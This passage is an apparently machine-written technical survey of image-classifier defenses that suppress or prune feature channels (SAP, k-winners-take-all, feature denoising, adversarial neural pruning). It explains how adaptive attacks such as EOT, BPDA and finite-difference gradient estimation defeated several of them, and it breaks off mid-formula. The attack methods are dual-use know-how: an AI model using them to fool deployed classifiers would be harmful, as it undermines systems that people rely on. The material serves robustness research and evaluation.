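# Defenses that suppress or recalibrate non-robust channels, and how they fared under adaptive attack

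## Channels, non-robust features and how robustness is tested

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In images, the change is usually too faint to notice, so a network might label a picture a truck when a person still sees a cat. Researchers have studied the effect in neural networks since about 2013 and have proposed many defenses, most of which failed when attacked carefully.

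Each layer of a convolutional image classifier outputs a set of feature maps, known as channels. Some researchers suspect that small perturbations cause errors mainly through a particular subset of these channels. One family of defenses therefore scores each channel, then shrinks, removes or repairs those that score badly. It is hard to establish whether this helps, because robustness is very easy to overestimate.

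### The attack setting

Given a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ with true label $y$, the attacker looks for an image $x'$ such that $f(x') \neq y$ and the distance between $x$ and $x'$ is at most some budget $\varepsilon$. Most work on channel defenses uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel value, the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The usual budget is $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker can raise or lower each of the image's 3,072 values by at most 8. Some papers write this budget as 0.031.

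In a white-box attack the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack the attacker can only query the network for its outputs, or build the perturbation on a different network and hope it transfers.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. Any measured value is an upper bound on the real one, because a better attack might succeed on images where this one failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack is enough to break a defense, so the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

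### What a channel is

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, large where the input resembles the filter's pattern and small elsewhere, and that grid is one channel. In ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network that many of these papers use, the penultimate layer has 512 of them. To get one number per channel, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, take the average over all positions in the grid, as is common. For a channel $k$ of height $H$ and width $W$:

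$$\hat f_k = \frac{1}{H \times W} \sum_{i=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{W} f_k(i,j)$$

An invented layer with three channels, each a 2-by-2 grid, shows what a defense might do with these averages.

| Channel | Grid on the clean image | Average, clean | Average, attacked | Multiplier | Average after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 0, 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
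| 3 | 0, 0, 0.4, 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

The attack has raised channel 3 from almost zero to 0.9. A designer with reason to distrust that channel multiplies its whole grid by 0.2, so the later layers receive values closer to those from the clean image. The list of multipliers is called the mask, and the designer derives it from numbers called channel scores. In several defenses, the scores come from an auxiliary classifier, which is small and attached to the intermediate layer.

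Even in this toy case, the mask does not correct channel 1, where the attack lowered a useful activation. Averaging also discards position. A grid of 4, 0, 0, 0 has the same average as channel 2, but the next convolution would produce quite different outputs for the two.

### Useful features and robust features

The idea that some channels deserve less trust than others borrows its vocabulary from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ from images to real numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. For simplicity they take two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

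$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\, y \cdot f(x) \,\right] \geq \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ in the allowed set $\Delta(x)$, chosen separately for every image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\, \inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta) \,\right] \geq \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second for every $\gamma \geq 0$. Suppose an attacker can push each of two features by 0.5 towards the wrong sign on every image. The feature whose average $y \cdot f(x)$ is 0.8 drops to 0.3 and remains useful. The other starts at 0.3 and drops to −0.2, so under attack it is evidence for the wrong class. Ordinary training does not select for robustness, because any feature that correlates with the label can lower the training loss.

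"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" gives rather convincing experimental evidence that non-robust features exist in real data. The researchers picked a random target class for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. Nearly all the new labels look wrong to a person. A new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. In a harsher version, the target class depended on the source class, so the visible content consistently pointed to a wrong label. Accuracy was still 43.7%, while guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must have carried information about the classes that generalises.

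In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept, as far as possible, only the features a robust network relied on. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with substantial robustness. Filtering out non-robust features can therefore work, which is the idea behind the channel defenses. But the experiment filtered the training data and trained a new network, whereas the defenses turn down channels in a network that has already learned to use them.

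Ilyas and colleagues allow that adversarial examples may have causes other than non-robust features, and cite a construction that does not exploit them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights that involve no feature of the data. A defense that suppresses non-robust features would not obviously stop them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether features that look like noise should count as useful. If they were as useful as natural image features, one would expect to learn good representations from them alone.

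Applying the definitions to single channels is a further step. For deep networks, Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations of the penultimate layer as the features, which a final linear classifier weights and adds up. Each feature in that layer contributes separately to the decision, so one can ask whether its contribution helps or hurts. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), on how robust and non-robust features entangle, also takes its features from this layer.

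Later convolutions and nonlinearities mix a channel in an earlier layer with its neighbours. The formulas can still be applied to the channel's spatial average, which is a function from images to numbers, but a channel that correlates weakly with the label by itself might matter a good deal in combination with others, or the reverse. Bai and colleagues extend the distinction to intermediate channels by analogy, writing that they "can also be robust or non-robust". This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the 2019 experiments did not test it. Computing the infimum in the second formula also means solving an attack problem for every channel, so a usable defense needs a score that is easier to compute.

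### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

The basic attacks use the same machinery as training, turned around. Training computes the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the weights and moves the weights to lower the loss. An attacker computes the gradient with respect to the pixels and moves the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step, moving every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction increases the loss:

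$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$. After each one it projects the result back into the allowed region (the operation $\Pi$), so that no pixel ends up more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

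A number after the name gives the steps, so PGD-20 is PGD with twenty.

Adversarial training puts such an attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a min-max problem over the weights $\theta$ and the perturbation $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

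The inner maximum is the attack, which searches the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ for the most damaging perturbation of each training image. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with seven steps of PGD. In the previous section's terms, the procedure penalises the network for relying on features that an attacker can flip.

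Their robust CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same wide architecture with ordinary training. The robust network's accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. These three figures come from the same weights and perturbation budget, so a robust accuracy means little unless the attack is reported with it.

Two variants of adversarial training recur as baselines. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) proposed TRADES, which trains for accuracy on clean images and penalizes any difference between the predictions on a clean image and its perturbed copy, with a tunable weight between the two terms. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) proposed MART, which puts extra emphasis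 on training images that the network already gets wrong. Most channel defenses are modules added to one of these training schemes, so the relevant measure is the gain over the same scheme without the module.

That gain depends on when training stops. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks become less robust on test images if training continues too long, even as the robust loss on the training images keeps falling. On CIFAR-10, with PGD-10 at the usual budget, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. They call this robust overfitting and also saw it on three other datasets.

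The drop of 8.2 points is larger than many of the improvements that papers in this area report. Rice and colleagues argue that early stopping alone matches the gains of virtually all the recent refinements of adversarial training they examined. TRADES, for example, had a published robust error of 43.4%, compared with 43.2% for plain adversarial training stopped at the right moment. Careful papers therefore report results for both the best checkpoint (the model saved at its peak) and the last. A module that looks good only at the last checkpoint may just be slowing the overfitting, which anyone can avoid by stopping earlier. Using test images to choose the best checkpoint also slightly inflates the result.

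### Better losses, and AutoAttack

PGD normally maximises the cross-entropy loss, the same quantity that training minimises. This has a weakness. Write $z_i$ for the network's raw score for class $i$ (its logit) and $p_i$ for the probability that the network derives from the logits. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

and when the network is nearly certain of the right answer, $p_y$ is close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, and the whole expression vanishes. PGD then has no direction to follow. An extremely confident network can look robust for this reason alone.

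The Carlini-Wagner loss avoids the probabilities and works on the margin between logits:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

This loss is positive exactly when a wrong class scores higher than the right one. In defense papers, "CW" in a results table often means PGD run on this loss, as it does for Mądry and colleagues, rather than the separate attack that Carlini and Wagner built around it.

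Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that the margin still depends on the scale of the logits. They divide it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logit to get the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For example, if three classes have logits 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the margin loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the network's decisions and the DLR loss unchanged, but the margin loss becomes −200 and the cross-entropy gradient is lost to rounding error.

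The effect occurs in real models. One CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy kept 79.67% under Croce and Hein's cross-entropy attack, but only 41.16% under their attack with a DLR loss. The cross-entropy result alone would suggest that the network was almost invulnerable.

They combined four attacks into a fixed ensemble, AutoAttack, whose settings nobody has to tune:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. This is PGD with momentum that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
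- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, also targeted, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision instead of spending a given budget.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries per image and no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, and for all but one it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models the difference exceeded 10 percentage points, and for 8 it exceeded 30. Models trained with plain adversarial training lost comparatively little. The model of Mądry and colleagues went from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and one from Rice and colleagues went from 58% to 53.42%. Robust accuracy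 from a sound PGD evaluation should thus drop by roughly three to five points under AutoAttack.

### Gradient masking

The worst of those models often suffered from gradient masking, in which the defense leaves the attacker without useful gradients, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses built in a way that causes this, which designers often do unintentionally. They distinguish three causes: the defense may contain an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding; it may be random, so that any single gradient is mostly noise; or its chain of computation may be so long that gradients vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a major 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and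 the other partly.

The best-known sign of gradient masking in a table of results is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. A white-box attacker has strictly more information, so if ignoring the gradient works better than following it, the gradient is misleading. Croce and Hein's results contain a clear case. On a network with winner-take-all activations, the white-box cross-entropy attack left 39.99% robust accuracy, the black-box Square Attack left 20.44%, and the white-box FAB attack found no adversarial examples.

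A second sign is a result that changes greatly with the choice of loss. For the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 44.75% with cross-entropy and 44.28% with the targeted DLR loss. Gaps of a few points are normal, but a gap of thirty or forty means that at least one of the losses no longer guides the attack effectively.

Athalye and colleagues list further signs. One-step attacks may do better than iterative ones, or random sampling may find adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed. Raising the perturbation budget may not raise the attack's success rate. An attack with no limit on the perturbation may sometimes fail, although it should always succeed because it can replace the whole image. The absence of all these signs is encouraging but not conclusive.

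### Adaptive attacks

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defense is fully specified, knowing how it works and limited only by the agreed budget and access. AutoAttack applies the same procedure to every network, so it is not adaptive in this sense. Croce and Hein present it as a minimal test.

Adaptive attacks rely heavily on two techniques from Athalye and colleagues. The first, expectation over transformation (EOT), handles randomness. If a defense applies a random transformation $t$ to its input, the attacker draws several samples of $t$ at each step, computes a gradient for each and follows the average, which approximates the gradient of the network's expected output. One of the 2018 defenses randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and had dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally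 impossible. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0.0%.

The second technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), handles operations that block the gradient. The attacker runs the real defense in the forward pass, but in the backward pass replaces the blocking operation with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the operation changes its input only slightly, the identity function will do. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, this defense had a reported robust accuracy of 80%. Perturbations copied from another network had already cut that to 67%, which was a warning sign, and BPDA cut it to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. A mask that switches channels fully on or off blocks gradients in much the same way.

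In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined, using techniques already in the literature. The defenses came from leading conferences, and nearly all had been tested with some attempt at an adaptive attack. Often the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without asking whether it suited theirs. Tramèr and colleagues recommend first attacking the complete defense end to end where it is differentiable, and adding complications only if that fails. They also insist that the attacker's loss be consistent, meaning that a higher loss corresponds to a stronger attack, because otherwise even an attack that optimises the loss perfectly may fail.

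Complicated defenses often depend mostly on one component. One of the thirteen defenses based its decision on four loss terms, and its designers had attacked all four together without success. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one term had much influence. They attacked that term, adjusted the resulting examples to evade the defense's detection step, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1%. They also found that many defenses combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training had been too weak against the modified network.

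"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defense needs its own analysis. For a network that rescales its channels, a natural starting point is the component that computes the channel scores. That component also receives the attacked image as input, so an attacker may be able to corrupt the scores along with the prediction.

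## Earlier defenses that prune or denoise intermediate features

Several defenses already altered the activations inside a network when Bai and colleagues proposed scoring whole channels in 2021. Stochastic activation pruning and k-winners-take-all set small activations to zero, and attackers later broke both almost completely. Feature denoising smooths the feature maps, and adversarial neural pruning learns which channels to remove. Both include adversarial training, so measuring how much the denoising or pruning adds requires a comparison with adversarial training alone.

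### Stochastic activation pruning

In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) proposed stochastic activation pruning (SAP), a defense that can be added to a trained network without further training. Each time the network runs, SAP randomly zeroes some activations in each layer and is more likely to keep large activations than small ones.

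SAP scores single activations, meaning individual cells of the feature maps, and ignores which channel they belong to. For a layer with activations $h_1, \dots, h_m$ it computes

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} |h_k|}$$

and draws $r$ times from this distribution, with replacement. An activation survives if at least one draw picks it, which happens with probability $q_j = 1 - (1 - p_j)^r$. SAP divides each survivor by $q_j$ and sets the rest to zero. The division keeps the expected value of every activation at $h_j$.

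Suppose a layer has activations 4, 3, 2 and 1, and SAP makes four draws. The largest activation survives with probability 0.87, and SAP scales it up to 4.6 if it does. The smallest survives with probability 0.34 and is scaled up to 2.9. With many more draws, almost every activation survives and the network behaves as it did without pruning, while fewer draws reduce accuracy on clean images. In their main experiments, Dhillon and colleagues made as many draws as the layer has activations.

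They justify SAP with game theory, treating the attacker and defender as players in a zero-sum game, where the best strategy is generally random, as in rock-paper-scissors. A network that prunes itself differently each time is harder to anticipate. But this argument does not favour SAP over other kinds of randomness. Dropout, which removes activations with equal probability, gave little robustness in their tests, as did Gaussian noise on the weights or activations. Pruning small weights without randomness gave no robustness, since the attacker could compute the gradient of the pruned network. They did not explain why SAP worked when the other random methods failed.

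They tested SAP on a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under an iterative gradient attack, with budgets measured on the 0–255 pixel scale. The largest budget is half the usual one. When attacking SAP itself, they averaged ten random gradients at each step.

| Network under attack | Network used to compute the attack | Budget 0 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
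| Original | Original | 89.8% | 66.3% | 50.1% | 31.0% |
| With SAP | With SAP | 83.3% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| With SAP | Original | 83.3% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 50.8% |

SAP seems to raise accuracy at budget 4 from 31.0% to 76.7%. But an attacker who ignored SAP and computed the perturbations on the original network lowered accuracy to 50.8%. This is the warning sign of gradient masking described earlier, where an attack with less information beats one with more. Dhillon and colleagues explained that attacks on SAP are noisier and require much more computation. That is probably correct, but it means the 76.7% largely measured how hard the optimisation was.

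They estimated that averaging 1,000 gradients for 512 images would take about six hours on eight GPUs. Athalye and colleagues argue that it is not meaningful to set artificial limits like this on an attacker's computing power, and that a defense that only slows attacks has not increased robustness.

Dhillon and colleagues also added SAP to a network trained partly on adversarial images. This made little difference at small budgets, but raised accuracy by 7.8 and 7.9 points at budgets of 16 and 32 under a single-step attack.

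#### The attack and its correction

Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP with expectation over transformation, averaging ten gradients at every step, each from a fresh random pruning. They also had to deal with exploding gradients, caused by dividing by values of $q_j$ close to zero. They reported that accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten, accuracy at 0.031 was below 10%.

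The figures in the usual account of SAP's failure came from a faulty reimplementation of the defense. SAP's first author and one of the three attackers published a correction, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020). The original SAP network averages its outputs over several forward passes, but Carlini left that step out when he reimplemented it. A single pass is less accurate, so he had to double the number of draws to recover the published clean accuracy of about 83%, which weakened the pruning.

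Dhillon and Carlini restored the correct number of draws and averaged the outputs over 100 passes. The 2018 attack then stopped working, and SAP's accuracy stayed at the level its designers had reported. Even after more than 10,000 steps, the attack reached its target class on fewer than half of the images.

They next looked for signs of gradient masking. Perturbations computed on the undefended network reached the target class 70% of the time, more often than those from the attack on SAP itself. This suggested using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They kept the random pruning in the forward pass, so the attack used the real defense's output, and removed it from the backward pass, so the gradient came from the ordinary network. Accuracy at 0.031 fell to 0.1%.

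So SAP provides practically no protection, as Athalye and colleagues had concluded, but averaging over its randomness was not enough to show this. Dhillon and Carlini caution that BPDA often makes attacks worse because it follows an incorrect gradient. It probably succeeded here because SAP leaves the expected activations unchanged, so the unpruned network is a close substitute for the pruned one. The 2018 results had already suggested this attack, since perturbations computed on the original network were more damaging.

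In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) attribute much of the robustness of other random defenses, those that inject noise, to obfuscated gradients. They also criticise treating Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs of obfuscated gradients as a sufficient test.

### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) designed the defense in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* to destroy useful gradients, which SAP hides only as a side effect. They doubted that adversarial examples could be eliminated without losing accuracy, and proposed making them "evasive rather than eliminated". Their defense therefore does not depend on small activations being non-robust.

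Most image classifiers use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. Xiao and colleagues replace it with k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets all the others to zero:

$$\phi_k(\mathbf{y})_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } \mathbf{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

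The sparsity ratio $\gamma$ sets $k$ as a fraction of the layer's size, so $\gamma = 0.1$ keeps a tenth of the values. In a convolutional layer, the method ranks the values from all channels together. Xiao and colleagues also considered ranking each channel's values separately, but found the joint ranking most effective.

Selecting the $k$ largest activations can cause sudden jumps in the network's output. In a layer with values 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50 and $k = 2$, the first two values are kept. A perturbation that lowers the second value by 0.02 removes it, and the third takes its place. The next layer then receives 2.00 through a different set of weights, which may have very different effects, so the output can change abruptly even though the image has hardly changed. ReLU doesn't cause this jump because an activation shrinks to zero before it disappears.

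Xiao and colleagues proved that such jumps are dense in wide layers. Consider a layer with $m$ inputs, $l$ outputs and random Gaussian weights. Scaling an input $x$ up or down does not change which outputs win, so they measure how far a second input $x'$ departs from the direction of $x$, and write this perpendicular distance as $d(x, x')$. If $d^2(x,x')/\lVert x \rVert^2 \geq \beta$, the two inputs have different winners with probability at least $1 - 2^{-m}$, provided that

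$$l \geq \Omega\left(\frac{m}{\gamma\beta} \log \frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\right)$$

A wider layer satisfies this for a smaller $\beta$, so smaller changes to the image are enough to switch the winners.

A second theorem helps explain how the network can be trained despite its unreliable gradient. In a sufficiently wide layer, different training images have almost entirely separate sets of winners, so adjusting the weights for one image hardly affects the others. The loss therefore changes fairly smoothly as the weights change, even though it jumps as the pixels change. Training did slow down when $\gamma$ was 0.2 or less, so Xiao and colleagues started with a larger ratio and reduced it in small steps.

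In tests of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031, k-WTA at $\gamma = 0.1$ raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 13.1% with ordinary training, from 43.6% to 50.7% with adversarial training, and from 49.8% to 55.0% with TRADES. The reported robust accuracy is the lowest over several attacks. With adversarial training, k-WTA reduced clean accuracy from 83.5% to 78.9%.

Xiao and colleagues argued that BPDA would fail because they knew of no smooth approximation of a k-WTA network and expected the errors of any approximation to build up from layer to layer. They also tested perturbations made on an independently trained copy of the network, which did less damage than the white-box attacks. They took this as evidence that k-WTA did not show the usual symptom of masked gradients. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of defenses under black-box attack, calls this kind of transfer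 test weak and points out that the attacker never queried the defended network.

#### How the attack worked

Tramèr and colleagues chose k-WTA because its success would have contradicted the common view that gradient masking is a fundamental flaw. They used the released networks with $\gamma = 0.1$, which had claimed robust accuracies of 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

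Before running any experiments, Tramèr and colleagues questioned the assumption that a gradient attack is always stronger than a black-box one. If an undefended network rounds its final outputs to a very fine grid, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a naive gradient attack fails. A black-box attacker can still tell how the outputs change by comparing them at two well-separated points. Tramèr and colleagues also doubted the transfer tests, because the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time and so cannot disprove a claimed robustness of 50% or less. The original PGD attacks had run for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts.

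The first attack, ordinary PGD run for 400 steps, made no steady progress. The loss fluctuated wildly, and when the attack did find an adversarial example, it seemed to do so by chance.

They then plotted the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class while moving from a clean image in a random direction, changing the input by at most 0.1%. The margin stayed roughly constant over very short distances, with a jump to a new level after each one. Each level corresponds to one set of winners. The gradient gives the slope within the current level but not the jumps, which account for most of the change.

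A made-up loss of one variable shows how badly this can mislead PGD. Suppose each level is 0.01 wide, and the loss falls by 0.1 from left to right within a level, then jumps up by 0.3 at the boundary. The slope is −10 wherever it exists, so an attacker trying to raise the loss moves left. But moving right across ten levels would raise the loss by 2, since it falls by 1 in total and jumps up by 3. Taking more steps or choosing step sizes more carefully would not help, because the gradient points the wrong way at nearly every point.

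Tramèr and colleagues therefore estimated the slope over a larger region. The conference version of their paper describes the method as finite differences from 20,000 small perturbations of the input. In its standard form, such an estimate is

$$g(x) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma^2 M} \sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \delta_j \left[ L(x + \delta_j) - L(x - \delta_j) \right]$$

where $L$ is the loss, $M$ is the number of perturbed images and each $\delta_j$ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The attacker moves the image both ways along each $\delta_j$ and gives more weight to directions in which the loss differs more. Tramèr and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 8/255, the same size as the attack budget, so that each comparison spans many jumps. In the longer version of the paper, the printed formula instead averages gradients taken at the displaced points. In the invented example above that average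 would still be −10, so the description as finite differences fits their explanation better.

The attack ran PGD for 100 steps, replacing the gradient with an estimate from 20,000 perturbations per step, which takes about two million evaluations per image. Accuracy fell to 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Square Attack, which needs far fewer evaluations, also sharply reduced the accuracy of a winner-take-all network in Croce and Hein's tests.

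In tests by Xiao and colleagues, an adversarially trained network with plain ReLU kept 43.6% accuracy under attack, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that k-WTA makes adversarial training worse. The jumps in k-WTA's output probably also weaken the attack used in training, so the network never learns to resist the worst perturbations.

Bai and colleagues later compared both defenses with CAS. Their k-WTA network had 50.72% accuracy under PGD-20 and 16.72% under a version of PGD that averages. Their SAP network fell from 46.35% to 19.98% when the attack averaged over its randomness. These drops of 34.0 and 26.4 points agree with the earlier findings that ordinary PGD greatly overstates the robustness of both defenses. Even the lower figures are probably too high, since Tramèr and colleagues reduced k-WTA to 0.16% and an attack other than averaging over the randomness finally broke SAP.

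### Feature denoising blocks

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) compared feature maps from clean and attacked images. A typical channel in the middle of a ResNet-50 responded mainly to meaningful parts of a clean image, but also responded to irrelevant background when the image was attacked. The perturbation was small in the pixels but grew as it passed through the layers, until the false activations could overwhelm the true ones. They therefore added blocks that smooth the feature maps.

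This noise was visible but difficult to measure. Adding a denoising block and retraining the network changes the size and distribution of all its features, so noise levels in two networks are hard to compare. The evidence for the mechanism is therefore mostly visual, and the case for the blocks depends on robust accuracy.

A denoising block has three parts. The first averages over positions. Let $x_i$ be the vector of all the channel values at position $i$. The best-performing version, a form of non-local means, replaces it with

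$$y_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j}{\sum_j w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \exp\left(\frac{\theta(x_i) \cdot \phi(x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Both sums run over all positions $j$ in the feature map, $d$ is the number of channels, and $\theta$ and $\phi$ are learned linear maps. Dividing by the sum of the $w_{ij}$ makes the weights add up to one. This is the same computation as self-attention in language models. Positions with similar features get more weight, wherever they are in the image, so an isolated false activation gets averaged with the values at similar positions, most of which lack it.

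The second part is a 1×1 convolution, $W$, which mixes the channels at each position separately. The third is a skip connection that adds the block's original input, so the output is $x_i + W y_i$. Averaging can damage real signal as well as noise, and the skip connection lets the network keep the signal. The network learns $W$ during training, which determines how much of the smoothed map is mixed in.

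The skip connection passes the noise on too, so the whole block probably dilutes noise more than it removes it. Xie and colleagues' before-and-after pictures, in which much of the noise disappears, show only the effect of the averaging step.

The block does not score or remove channels. It also has no randomness or rounding, so an attacker can compute gradients through the whole network as usual. This makes its reported robustness more believable than that of SAP or k-WTA.

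#### Separating the blocks from the training

Xie and colleagues tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with perturbations of up to 16 on the pixel scale. Their model reached 55.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD, against 27.9% for the best earlier system. Most of this improvement came from their adversarially trained ResNet-152, which reached 52.5% without any denoising blocks. Adding four blocks and training in the same way contributed the other 3.2 points.

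The other 24.6 points reflect a different base architecture and very thorough adversarial training, which ran 30 steps of PGD for every batch of images and updated the weights only on attacked images. Training the baseline took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs. Making the network deeper also helped. A ResNet-101 without blocks kept 49.7%, so moving to the ResNet-152 gained 2.8 points, nearly as much as adding the blocks did.

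Ablations by Xie and colleagues suggest that the block's general design mattered more than the choice of filter. The convolution and the skip connection both contributed to the result. Non-local means worked best, but blocks with a bilateral, mean or median filter also improved robustness over having no block. The researchers were surprised that the mean filter helped, since it blurs real structure along with noise.

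The 3.2-point gain is plausible but comes from a fairly easy test. Each attack aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class out of 999, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Athalye and colleagues think researchers attacking ImageNet defenses should use targeted attacks and those proposing defenses should test against untargeted ones, because those are the harder tasks for each group. An untargeted attack would lower accuracy with and without the blocks, and might change the gain. Increasing the attack from ten steps to 2,000 also lowered the denoising network's accuracy by 13.1 points, to 42.6%, although Xie and colleagues report that the blocks helped consistently.

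A network with these blocks also won the defense track of the 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses. It scored 50.6% against 48 unknown attackers, about 10 points ahead of the runner-up, where an image counted as correct only if the network classified every attacker's version of it correctly. The attackers had no access to the network. The winning entry also used the same heavy adversarial training, so the result does not show how much the blocks themselves contributed.

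### Adversarial neural pruning

SAP and k-WTA use the size of an activation as its score. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, proposed a measure that refers directly to attacks. They conjecture that the main cause of adversarial vulnerability is distortion of the features inside the network. They define the vulnerability of feature $k$ in layer $l$ as the average amount by which an attack changes it:

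$$v(z_{lk}, \tilde z_{lk}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}} \, \lVert z_{lk} - \tilde z_{lk} \rVert$$

Here $z_{lk}$ is the feature's value on a clean image and $\tilde z_{lk}$ its value on the attacked copy. Averaging over the $N_l$ features in each layer, and then over the layers before the logits, gives the vulnerability of the whole network:

$$V = \frac{1}{L-2} \sum_{l=1}^{L-2} \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{k=1}^{N_l} v(z_{lk}, \tilde z_{lk})$$

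The method then trains two sets of parameters together. The masks $M$ decide which features the network keeps, and they minimise the classification loss on attacked images:

$$\min_M \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta} L(\theta \odot M, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

where $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication. The weights $\theta$ minimise the usual adversarial training loss $J$ plus a penalty on vulnerability:

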